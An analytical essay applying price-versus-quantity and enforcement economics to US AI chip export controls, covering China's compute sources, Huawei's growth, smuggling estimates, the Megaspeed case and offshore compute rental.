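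A chip can do harm for as long as it works, so damage depends on how many chips a country has, but a yearly cap limits only how many it adds. Carbon dioxide raises the same problem, and many economists came to favour taxing it because each extra tonne emitted in a year does nearly the same damage. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price on greenhouse gas emissions would bring almost five times the gain of a quantity limit. If the damage from each extra tonne were high enough to justify a strict limit, the best policy would be to stop emitting almost entirely.

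This reasoning applies to chips when a country already has a lot of them. Suppose that the damage from one more chip is proportional to the number already there, and that a yearly cap lets in up to 50,000 more. In a country with 500,000 chips, the last new chip does about 10% more damage than the first, so the damage from each extra chip is nearly constant and a fee would work well. In a country with 20,000 chips, the last new chip does 3.5 times as much damage as the first, so a firm limit is worth more.

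Newell and Pizer prefer prices except when the existing total is less than twenty times the yearly addition, or when costs and benefits grow apart by more than 10% a year. At the start of 2025 the world had about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, and companies sold another 13 million that year. The existing total was about half the yearly addition, so the first exception applies to the world as a whole.

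The main caps in the Diffusion Rule and the H200 rule count cumulative shipments, which comes close to limiting the total number of chips rather than the number added each year. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders had a yearly limit, so the total number of chips imported under it could have kept growing.

These cumulative limits don't account for chips wearing out. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people in the industry disagree about how many, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Demand for old chips is strong. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which xAI opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. So a chip exported by mistake stays useful for years. Its share of the world's computing power shrinks much faster than the chip wears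 out, because the total grows so fast, but that is reassuring only if the danger depends on that share rather than on the absolute amount of computing power.

### Is the number of chips a good guide to danger?

Every curve so far is based on the assumption that danger depends on computing power. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that the American government adopted this assumption because chips are easy to count, and that the assumption leaves out many of the ways to make a weapon with AI. The Ukrainian military uses small models on Nvidia Jetson Orins, which are about 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a Chinese-made image dataset, is designed for training software to find the radar and missile parts of American and allied destroyers. Neither application needs nearly as much computing power as a frontier training run.

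Gupta and Reddie also blame the assumption for the instability of American policy. The government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so chip limits became something to bargain over when commercial priorities changed. They would rather test AI systems for weapons-related abilities, using up-to-date benchmarks. Such tests would be a better guide to the danger of a finished model, but a government has to decide whether to export a chip before anyone has trained a model on it.

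Chinese developers built strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that American rules allowed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They point to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, where Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That growth shows that the models are cheap and good enough, but not that they are as capable as American ones, since many customers choose on price.

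A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training run without needing the chips for it, so a chip count doesn't reflect that benefit. Preventing distillation would take rules for the company that offers the stronger model rather than for chip buyers.

The main reply is that a developer with more computing power still has an advantage, because better methods help everyone who knows about them. If a new technique halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company with 500,000 chips can use it too, and still has ten times as much computing power as a company with 50,000. The larger company will often find the technique first, because testing training methods takes a lot of chips.

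The designs of Chinese models show signs of the shortage. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves computing power. Nesov argues that Chinese models of the same size would be better if they used more of their weights at once, and that their developers plausibly lack the computing power to train or run them that way. DeepSeek's engineers also had to limit how many servers each piece of text could be sent to, to reduce traffic on slow connections.

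In Epoch AI's comparison of hacking ability, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the best closed models. Not all of that gap is due to chips, since talent, data and methods matter too, and distillation may have narrowed it. But even a six-month lead gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone can download a model that exploits them.

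Drone targeting software needs so little computing power that neither a plausible cap nor guards at a data centre would prevent it. This kind of harm adds the same amount to total damage however many advanced chips a country buys, so it is no reason to prefer a cap to a conduct standard, or the reverse.

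## How uncertain are the costs of holding chips back?

Weitzman's choice between a price and a quantity matters only because governments misjudge costs. In 2026, American officials couldn't predict sales they had already approved. China had received none of the permitted H200s by April. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there in the three months to 25 October, but stopped selling them there in November.

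### What buyers and sellers lose

A buyer who can't get a chip loses the difference between what the chip is worth to it and the price. Black-market and dealer prices roughly indicate the size of that loss. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement result in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. If the chip normally sells for $30,000, a 25% tariff brings it to $37,500, so the university was paying about $28,000 more than that per card.

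The sample is only two cards, and the price probably includes tax and a dealer's margin. Beijing's import limits also raise prices, so US policy doesn't explain the whole price gap. By late October, a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times its level a year earlier, but it's possible that nobody paid that price.

Nvidia's loss depends on whether it can sell to other customers instead. At $30,000 each, the 850,000 H200s that CNAS thought the rule would let China buy would bring in $25.5 billion, 22% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. But if TSMC's factories are full, Nvidia can use the same capacity to make chips for other customers and lose almost nothing. So the lost sales could range from nearly zero to $25.5 billion, and the lost profit is smaller.

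### Does holding chips back help Huawei?

Chinese chipmakers gain customers when American ones can't sell. This cost is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how quickly Huawei can expand. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee titled *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cites the Institute for Progress' estimate that Huawei would make computing power equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The institute put American output at the equivalent of about 6.89 million. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

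Shipments suggest that Huawei may be near or above the top of the institute's range. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the research firm IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%.

The speed of those Huawei chips depends on the model. At the conversion rates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, 572,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910Bs would equal about 77,000 B300s, and the same number of 910Cs would equal about 176,000. Huawei may have made some of the chips in 2025, so this is an imperfect test of the estimate. But even if Huawei made twice the institute's upper figure in 2026, that would be only about 5% of American output.

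At the end of September, Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures put Nvidia ahead in the first half of 2026, though Huawei could have overtaken it since. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. IDC found that the five largest Chinese suppliers had 47% of it in the first half.

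Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips from the first half of 2025, while Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000, replacing at most about half of the missing chips by number. If most of the missing chips were H20s, Huawei probably more than replaced their raw speed, because a 910C is about five times as fast as an H20 on 8-bit numbers. But the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running models than its raw speed suggests.

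None of this shows that American controls caused Huawei's growth. Huang (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Feith replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance began before the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable controls. That is a good argument that China would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway, but a weaker one that it would have done so as quickly, since a company with a guaranteed market can more easily pay for new factories.

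Events in 2026 weakened Huang's case somewhat. Washington allowed H200 sales to China, but Beijing blocked most of them to reduce its dependence on American technology, so Huawei would have had a protected market even without a US cap. Beijing might have been less wary if the United States hadn't cut off its supply in 2022, but there is no way to test this.

Huawei's main limit at present seems to be memory. China can probably make plenty of processors, but it lacks the fast memory chips that go beside them. Its output could grow a lot in 2027 and 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. If a government sets a cap for several years, Chinese chips will probably replace more of the chips it holds back each year.

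### Allies and paperwork

Strained alliances could be one of the largest costs, but they are hard to put in dollars. China can't make the best chips partly because the Netherlands, under an arrangement with Washington dating from 2019, denies it the most advanced lithography machines. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China large amounts of other chipmaking equipment. Washington needs the Dutch and Japanese governments' help to stop those sales, and a cap that offends them could make that help harder to get. The Diffusion Rule exempted both countries but capped many of the Netherlands' partners in the European Union.

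Opponents can retaliate too. The Commerce Department wrote a rule in 2025 that would have extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. It shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to respond, according to Feith.

The official estimate of compliance costs is very small and covers only filling in the form. BIS expected the H200 rule to add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year across about 100 extra applications, or 17 minutes each. That leaves out the laboratory tests, customer checks and guards. Huang's testimony lists some of what Nvidia has added, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, a board committee on export controls and software to detect smuggling, but gives no costs. The $5,000 a chip in the model of caps and standards is therefore still a guess. Large cloud companies already guard their buildings and might pay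 far less, while small ones might pay far more.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

A forecast written before the summer of 2026 gave a median estimate of 320,000 or so B300-equivalents for the computing power China would acquire during the year, equal to about 800,000 H100s by 8-bit speed. It gave a 90% chance that the total would fall between 150,000 and 600,000 B300-equivalents. The table compares the forecast with what had happened by early December.

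| Source | Forecast share | B300-equivalents | What had happened by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200s, imported legally | About 60% | 192,000 | Nvidia sold perhaps 80,000 chips (about 32,000 B300-equivalents) in one quarter, then stopped |
| Huawei chips made in China | About 25% | 80,000 | Shipments equal to 77,000–176,000 in the first half alone |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries | About 15% | 48,000 | Unknown |

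So far, the forecast has been much too high for the H200s. Its 192,000 B300-equivalents equal about 480,000 H200s in 8-bit speed. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce Department official said in mid-July that deliveries had begun but in very limited numbers. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and AsiaOne reported in November that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

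The buyers wanted more H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. That figure came from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia said it had sold to China in the quarter. If the figure is right, Beijing could take the H200 total from far below the forecast to well above it by approving these imports.

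Morrison Foerster notes that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. So if the 600,000 chips were legal exports, they would count against the 50% limit and use up about 70% of the 850,000 chips that CNAS thought the limit allowed, even though no one on the mainland can use them.

### Why substitutes matter

A cap prevents harm only if the refused buyer doesn't get a chip elsewhere. Suppose a chip would do $16,000 of harm and earn Nvidia $10,000. If the buyer has no alternative, holding the chip back prevents all $16,000 of harm. If there is an even chance that the buyer will get an equally powerful chip elsewhere, holding it back prevents only $8,000 of harm on average, and Nvidia still loses $10,000.

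ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China could already use, and from where. The figures predate the H200 sales and are in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

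The total is about 2.8 million, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, worked backwards from what Chinese models need, is almost the same. Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for chips inside China.

About two-thirds of the total was rented or Chinese-made, and an American cap on shipments to China would have limited neither. Rented chips may be a poor replacement for some purposes. ChinaTalk wrote that delays over long distances would rule them out for training large models, though one reader replied that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. If the remote-access rule of November 2026 ends this renting, a cap on shipments will prevent more harm than before.

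If Huawei sells every chip it can make, a company that Nvidia turns away can get a Huawei chip only by outbidding another Chinese company, so China as a whole has no more chips than before. A cap can therefore work well in the short run even when every individual buyer seems to have an alternative. Over several years, though, the higher prices pay for more factories, whose chips can replace the ones Nvidia doesn't sell.

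Substitutes also limit how strict a conduct standard can be. A buyer accepts guards, customer checks and inspections only because the American chip is still the better deal. If the best uncontrolled chip would leave the buyer $8,000 worse off, the buyer will accept up to $8,000 in compliance costs. Once Huawei halves that gap, the buyer will switch if compliance costs more than $4,000.

The buyers with the most to hide are likely to be the first to switch to uncontrolled chips. Suppose a standard leaves a residual exposure (h) of 0.4 for the buyers who comply, but a quarter of all chips are uncontrolled, with an exposure of 1. The average is then 0.55, above the 0.41 that a standard had to stay below to beat a cap in the model with steeply rising damage. But a cap would also drive some buyers to uncontrolled chips, so the standard's disadvantage is smaller than it looks.

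### How mistakes enter each instrument

In the same model, the best cap with slowly rising damage was 20,000 chips, assuming the government judged demand correctly. If demand is $10,000 a chip higher than the government expected, the 20,000th chip is worth $40,000 and does $30,000 of harm, and the cap should have been 25,000. If demand is $10,000 lower, that chip is worth only $20,000, and the cap should have been 15,000. In both cases, the 20,000 chips allowed under the cap do $400 million of harm in total.

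Under a conduct standard that leaves an exposure of 0.4, buyers purchase 35,000 chips when demand is low, causing $238 million in harm, and 55,000 when it is high, causing $462 million. The government has to accept that a boom in AI will bring more chips and more danger, even if every data centre follows the rules.

American caps have been set both too low and too high. The Diffusion Rule's country cap would have been far too small for a single Malaysian campus, while the H200 limit was about ten times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October. A limit that high won't restrict sales until Beijing allows more purchases.

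### Does the 50% clause adjust in the right way?

An indexed cap can correct some of these mistakes. To see when it does, suppose the loss from a cap grows with the square of its distance from the ideal quantity. Let v_q be the typical percentage swing in the ideal quantity, v_x the typical swing in the index, and ρ the correlation between them. With a fixed cap, the average squared error is v_q². With a cap proportional to the index, it is

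v_x² + v_q² − 2ρ × v_x × v_q.

This is smaller than v_q² when

**ρ > v_x/(2v_q),**

which is Newell and Pizer's condition. In the model, the ideal cap swings by 25%. If the index swings by 40%, the correlation has to exceed 0.8 before indexing helps. If it swings by 10%, a correlation of 0.2 is enough. At a correlation of 0.5, the jumpy index almost doubles the average loss compared with a fixed cap, while the calm one cuts it by about a quarter.

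The H200 clause sets China's limit at half of all shipments to American customers since the chip's launch, so the limit responds slowly to changes in American sales. Suppose American customers have received 1.7 million H200s, as CNAS's figures imply, and are buying another 100,000 each quarter. China's limit is then 850,000 and rises by 50,000 a quarter. If American purchases double to 200,000 a quarter, the limit after a year will be 1.25 million instead of 1.05 million, a difference of only 19%. The limit will double only when American customers have received another 1.7 million chips.

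A surge in American demand would raise the 50% limit, but it would also tighten the clause against delaying American orders, leaving the exporter fewer chips to spare. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how many chips China will get.

The indexed cap is gradually turning into a fixed one. The H200's limit will stop growing once American buyers move on from that chip, and newer chips won't add to the cap. The GB300 is too fast to earn an allowance for China, and a slower chip launched later apparently wouldn't earn one either, because BIS's summary of the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

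A government worried about China's position relative to America would want the limit to rise with total American computing power, but this index follows sales of one ageing product. A better index would be the total speed of all the AI chips shipped to American customers, with the limit set at a much smaller percentage. For comparison, 850,000 H200s equal about 5% of the Institute for Progress' estimate of American output in 2026.

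### Who gets the permitted chips?

Any cap that holds back chips people want requires some way to decide who gets the rest. The government could sell the permits or have officials hand them out. In the earlier example, a country's buyers want 50,000 chips, each worth $1 less than the last. If the government caps sales at 30,000 and auctions the permits, the buyers who value chips most will win them and gain $1.05 billion in total before paying for the permits. Each permit will sell for about $20,000, which brings the government $600 million.

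If officials issue permits without knowing what each chip is worth, and each order has the same three-in-five chance of approval, buyers gain only $750 million. The other $300 million is lost because some chips go to people who barely need them. Buyers also have a reason to spend money persuading officials. Huang lobbied for months before the Trump administration changed its H200 policy.

An auction also gives the government information that Weitzman assumed it lacked. If permits sell for $20,000, the last chip is worth about $20,000 more than its price to its buyer, and officials can compare that with the harm they think the chip would do. If permits sell for $5,000, the cap is probably too loose, unless officials think the last chip does less than $5,000 of harm. The price of the university's $65,000 H200s is an accidental and much cruder version of the same signal.

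But the highest bidder may be the most dangerous. A military laboratory with a state budget could outbid every hospital, and a large company could buy permits mainly to keep chips away from smaller rivals. Officials can turn these buyers away, as BIS does now by approving Chinese companies one at a time. Beijing then makes its own choice among the approved companies.

American law also complicates an auction, because a court might treat the price of a permit as an unconstitutional export tax, and the 2018 export control law bars BIS from charging fees for licence applications. A foreign government with a national allowance could hold an auction within its own borders.

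As a compromise, officials could screen buyers first and then auction permits among those who pass. That would get most chips to the buyers who value them most while keeping out those officials already know are dangerous. It wouldn't stop a winner from renting its chips to somebody who failed the screening.

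## How does each instrument invite evasion?

A cap invites evasion by making chips scarce. In the model of caps and standards, a cap of 20,000 chips makes the next chip worth $30,000 more than its normal price to a buyer who can't get one legally. A seller who evades the cap makes money if doing so costs less than that premium, counting the risk of getting caught. The reward for cheating is smaller under a conduct standard, because a data centre that only pretends to guard its chips and check its customers saves the $5,000 a chip that real compliance would cost.

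This makes standards look easier to enforce, but only for buyers who could comply. A military laboratory can't pass the customer checks however much it spends, so by cheating it gains the full value of the chips, which in the model is $50,000 for the first one. The buyers with the strongest reason to break a standard are therefore the ones the government most wants to stop.

Real smugglers earn premiums of the same order as the model's $30,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares manufacturers' prices with resale prices for chips smuggled into China. In one case, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, a premium of roughly $26,500 each. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of about $10,000 each. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put smugglers' likely profits from three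 reported cases at $140 million, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

### When does breaking a rule pay?

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice, in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The deterrent is the expected penalty, which is the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. Judges and lawyers of the time commonly believed that raising the probability had more effect than raising the punishment.

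In Becker's model, the government chooses the combination of policing and punishment that minimises the total cost of crime, police, courts and prisons. It doesn't try to prevent every offence, because catching people costs money. Since fines cost little to collect, some economists concluded that a government should set them as high as possible and save money by catching fewer people.

If smugglers earn a premium of $26,500 a chip and the authorities catch a quarter of them, the penalty must be at least $106,000 a chip to deter smuggling. CNAS thought that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties above $200 million. For 2,400 chips, the size of one reported order, $200 million would be about $83,000 a chip, or about $21,000 after allowing for the one-in-four chance of being caught. The law therefore allows penalties of roughly the right size, but only if the government always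 demands the maximum and the smuggler can pay it. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of research on enforcement, cites evidence that American corporations put their riskiest operations into subsidiaries with few assets, which limits what a court can collect.

Heyes applies Becker's reasoning to standards. A firm complies if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty. If the penalty is the same for any violation, a stricter standard raises the cost of complying without raising the expected penalty, so some firms stop complying. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument in 1979. As Jones (1989) summarises their advice in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, an agency that can't afford full enforcement should usually choose a looser standard than it otherwise would.

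Suppose ten data centres of equal size could each remove 30% of the harm from their chips. This would cost the first data centre $1,000 a chip, the second $2,000, and so on up to $10,000 for the tenth. Removing 60% would cost each three times as much.

| Standard | Expected penalty per chip | Who complies | Share of all harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 30% | $8,500 for any violation | Eight centres | 24% |
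| Remove 60% | $8,500 for any violation | Two centres | 12% |
| Remove 60% | $8,500 for every 30 points of shortfall | Four centres in full, four halfway | 36% |

When every violation carries the same penalty, doubling the strictness of the standard halves its effect. Jones showed that Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice depends on how the penalty is structured, as the last row illustrates. When the penalty grows with the shortfall, a centre that can't afford to meet the strict standard still has a reason to comply partially. Arguedas (2008), in *Pollution Standard Setting Under Costly Monitoring and Sanctioning*, likewise found that getting firms to comply may require a fairly lenient standard.

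BIS's most obvious threat, to cut off a data centre's supply of chips, is the same penalty for small and large violations. An operator that expects to lose its supply over one careless customer check loses nothing more by abandoning the checks altogether. BIS can also impose fines, which it could scale to the violation.

Firms can also spend money on looking compliant. Heyes describes factories that might set up clean areas for inspectors to see, and concludes that more frequent inspections can make matters worse by making concealment more worthwhile. In 1979, the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sites listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Another early American study found that 65% of industrial sites broke the limits at some point. These sites were in violation only 11% of the time, and their excess emissions came to 10% of what the standards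 allowed.

Nobody has published comparable figures for chip standards. If data centres behaved like those factories, most would break the rules now and then. Occasional violations add little to a year's pollution, but a single lapse can be enough for a model to be stolen. A data centre that leaves its weights unguarded 11% of the time may lose them all in that time.

### A cap that leaks

Smuggling can be added to the model. Write Q for the cap, e for the number of smuggled chips, f for the expected penalty per chip, and g for how quickly the cost of smuggling rises with each further chip. Smugglers bring in chips until the next one is worth only what it costs them:

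a − b(Q + e) = f + ge, so

**e = (a − bQ − f)/(b + g).**

As before, quantities are in blocks of 5,000 chips and values are in units of $5,000 a chip. If the cap is 4, the expected penalty is 2 and the rise in smuggling costs is 1, then e = (10 − 4 − 2)/2 = 2, so smugglers bring in 10,000 chips on top of the 20,000 legal ones.

Buyers now get 42 units of value from their chips, the chips do 30 units of damage, and smugglers spend 2 units on smuggling. The net benefit is 10 units, or $250 million, compared with 16 units, or $400 million, when nobody cheats. Fines don't count because they only move money to the government. The $250 million includes what the smugglers' customers gain, since Becker's method subtracts lawbreakers' gains from the harm they do. A government that ignored lawbreakers' gains and costs would calculate a net benefit of $50 million.

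Smuggling partly offsets a tighter cap. Each legal chip the government removes leads to b/(b + g) of a smuggled chip, or half a chip here. If smuggling costs rose three times as fast, it would be a quarter.

Once the government accounts for smuggling, the best cap is about 13,300 chips. Smugglers then bring in another 13,300, and the yield is $267 million, only slightly better than with the old cap. Under a complete ban, they bring in 20,000 chips, as many as the original cap allowed, but the yield is $200 million instead of $400 million because smugglers spend the other $200 million getting the chips past the ban. The model does not account for how much easier a ban is to check.

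Buyers would evade a fee too. Montero (2002), in *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement*, adds evasion to Weitzman's comparison of the two instruments. If the government knows the cost and benefit curves and accounts for cheating, a price and a quantity work equally well. If it is unsure of the curves, evasion strengthens the case for a quantity over a price. An earlier version, *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement* (Montero 1999), adds that the quantity always does better when the two curves are equally steep.

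The curves are equally steep in this example, and the results match Montero's. If smuggling to avoid a fee costs the same as smuggling past a cap, the best fee is about $23,300 a chip. When the government knows demand, the fee and the best cap each yield $267 million. When demand may turn out $10,000 a chip higher or lower than expected, the fee still yields $267 million on average, but the cap yields $279 million. Under the cap, smuggling rises and falls with demand, so the total number of chips partly follows demand, as it would under Kaplow and Shavell's rising tax.

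Evasion is therefore a poor reason to replace a cap with a fee, although smuggling still reduces the cap's value by more than $120 million in the example. This result assumes that governments enforce both equally well. *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities* (Rohling, 2010) shows that when governments enforce quantities more strictly than prices, comparing only the slopes of the curves can lead to the wrong choice.

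### A standard that some buyers ignore

Suppose the standard leaves a residual exposure (h) of 0.3 where buyers obey it. With full compliance, the standard yields $832 million. If a share x of the chips belongs to buyers who ignore it, and those chips have an exposure of 1, the average exposure is 0.3 + 0.7x. The standard does better than the leaky cap as long as that average stays below about 0.69, so the buyers of about 55% of the chips could ignore the standard before the cap became the better choice.

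The result is fairly robust. Even with about 44% non-compliance, the standard could still do as well as a cap that nobody evades. If cheats use the $5,000 they save on each chip to buy more chips, the 55% becomes 56%.

But this calculation assumes that cheating is random, so that a cheat's chips are no more dangerous than anyone else's. The 55% is really a share of the potential harm rather than of the chips. If a cheat's chip is r times as dangerous as a compliant buyer's, and the average danger per chip stays the same, the share of chips that can break the rules falls to

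0.55/(0.55 + 0.45r).

| Danger of a cheat's chip compared with a compliant buyer's | Share of chips that can break the standard before the leaky cap does better |
|---|---|
| The same | 55% |
| 3 times | 29% |
| 10 times | 11% |
| 30 times | 4% |

A government could therefore be worse off with a standard that 90% of chips comply with than with a leaky cap. The higher ratios are plausible if most violators are military laboratories.

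The leaky cap has the same weakness, because nobody checks who buys smuggled chips. If each smuggled chip had twice the potential for harm of a legal one, the cap's $250 million gain would become a $200 million loss. Which instrument suffers more depends on who the cheats are, and the known buyers are a mixture. One of the largest orders in Epoch AI's list, for 2,400 chips, came from a Chinese electrical appliance company. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes buyers that the US government had specifically tried to exclude.

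### How many smuggled chips have reached China?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI based this figure on indictments and news investigations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling had been discovered. This gives a median of about 530,000.

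The other estimate starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is about 700,000 chips, with an even wider range. The published estimate combines the two, giving more weight to the first.

The estimated total of diverted computing power depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's range includes both 10% and 80%, and the same list of cases gives a total eight times larger at 10% than at 80%. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power on that list. One involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and the other involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*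 (2026) describes the indictment of three people accused of conspiring to divert servers to China. Epoch AI puts the servers at $2.5 billion, but the indictment explicitly traces only about $510 million worth to China.

CNAS's estimate for 2024 alone ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be about 10% of the training computing power China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%. CNAS extrapolated from known cases, as Epoch AI did. It also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, whose stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s. Sellers may exaggerate their stocks, and more than one may advertise the same chips.

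Epoch AI's own figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's total estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is well within Epoch AI's range. The three estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled the black market largely as CNAS had.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the value per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

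But two countries' customs records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country usually records where it sent them, so servers that travel from Malaysia to China through a third country could produce the same gap. Not every server contains AI chips, either. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but would be weak evidence of it by itself.

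Smuggling also seems to respond to the rules, as the model predicts. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into the country by July. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the rise to the tighter controls. Part also came from smugglers switching to faster chips, since the number of chips grew only from 169,000 to 280,000. These figures are too rough to show whether smuggling replaces half of the legal chips removed or a tenth.

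The expected penalty has probably risen since then. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an arrest in October over servers bound for China. These cases could mean that smuggling has become riskier or that it has increased.

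### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the best-known case of possible diversion. The company bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia's own inspections found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, as possible smuggling, though it allows that none of them may have gone to China.

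The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In a joint statement, the two departments said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred".

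*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's later findings. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Nvidia had also undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through partners by 50,000 in figures it gave American officials. Nvidia says that the ban is still in place and that the Commerce Department has since let it send parts and replacements. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found.

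Those 17,544 chips have a combined TPP of about 1.05 billion, a third more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Malaysia's ordinary buyers over three years. With a cap, officials can notice a problem from the quantity alone, whereas under the rules at the time, Megaspeed's purchases were suspicious only if someone asked where the chips were going.

But the same case also shows how a cap can encourage smuggling through nearby countries. If Megaspeed's chips did go to China, the near-ban on sales there made smuggling them worthwhile. A cap on Malaysia would have made chips scarcer there too, giving smugglers a second market.

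### Renting instead of smuggling

Until November 2026, most Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips, because they could legally rent them abroad. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, and quoted a Singapore data-centre executive who called the region "an obvious choice". SemiAnalysis identified ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. By one forecast, the biggest joint site of ByteDance and Oracle, also in Southeast Asia, would reach perhaps the equivalent of 625,000 H100s in the summer of 2026, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

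Estimates of the total rented vary even more than those for smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from rentals reported by journalists. The upper one counts every chip available to rent, and Chinese companies can't have been renting all of them. ChinaTalk's best estimate is about 1 million, which is still higher than any of the median estimates for smuggling.

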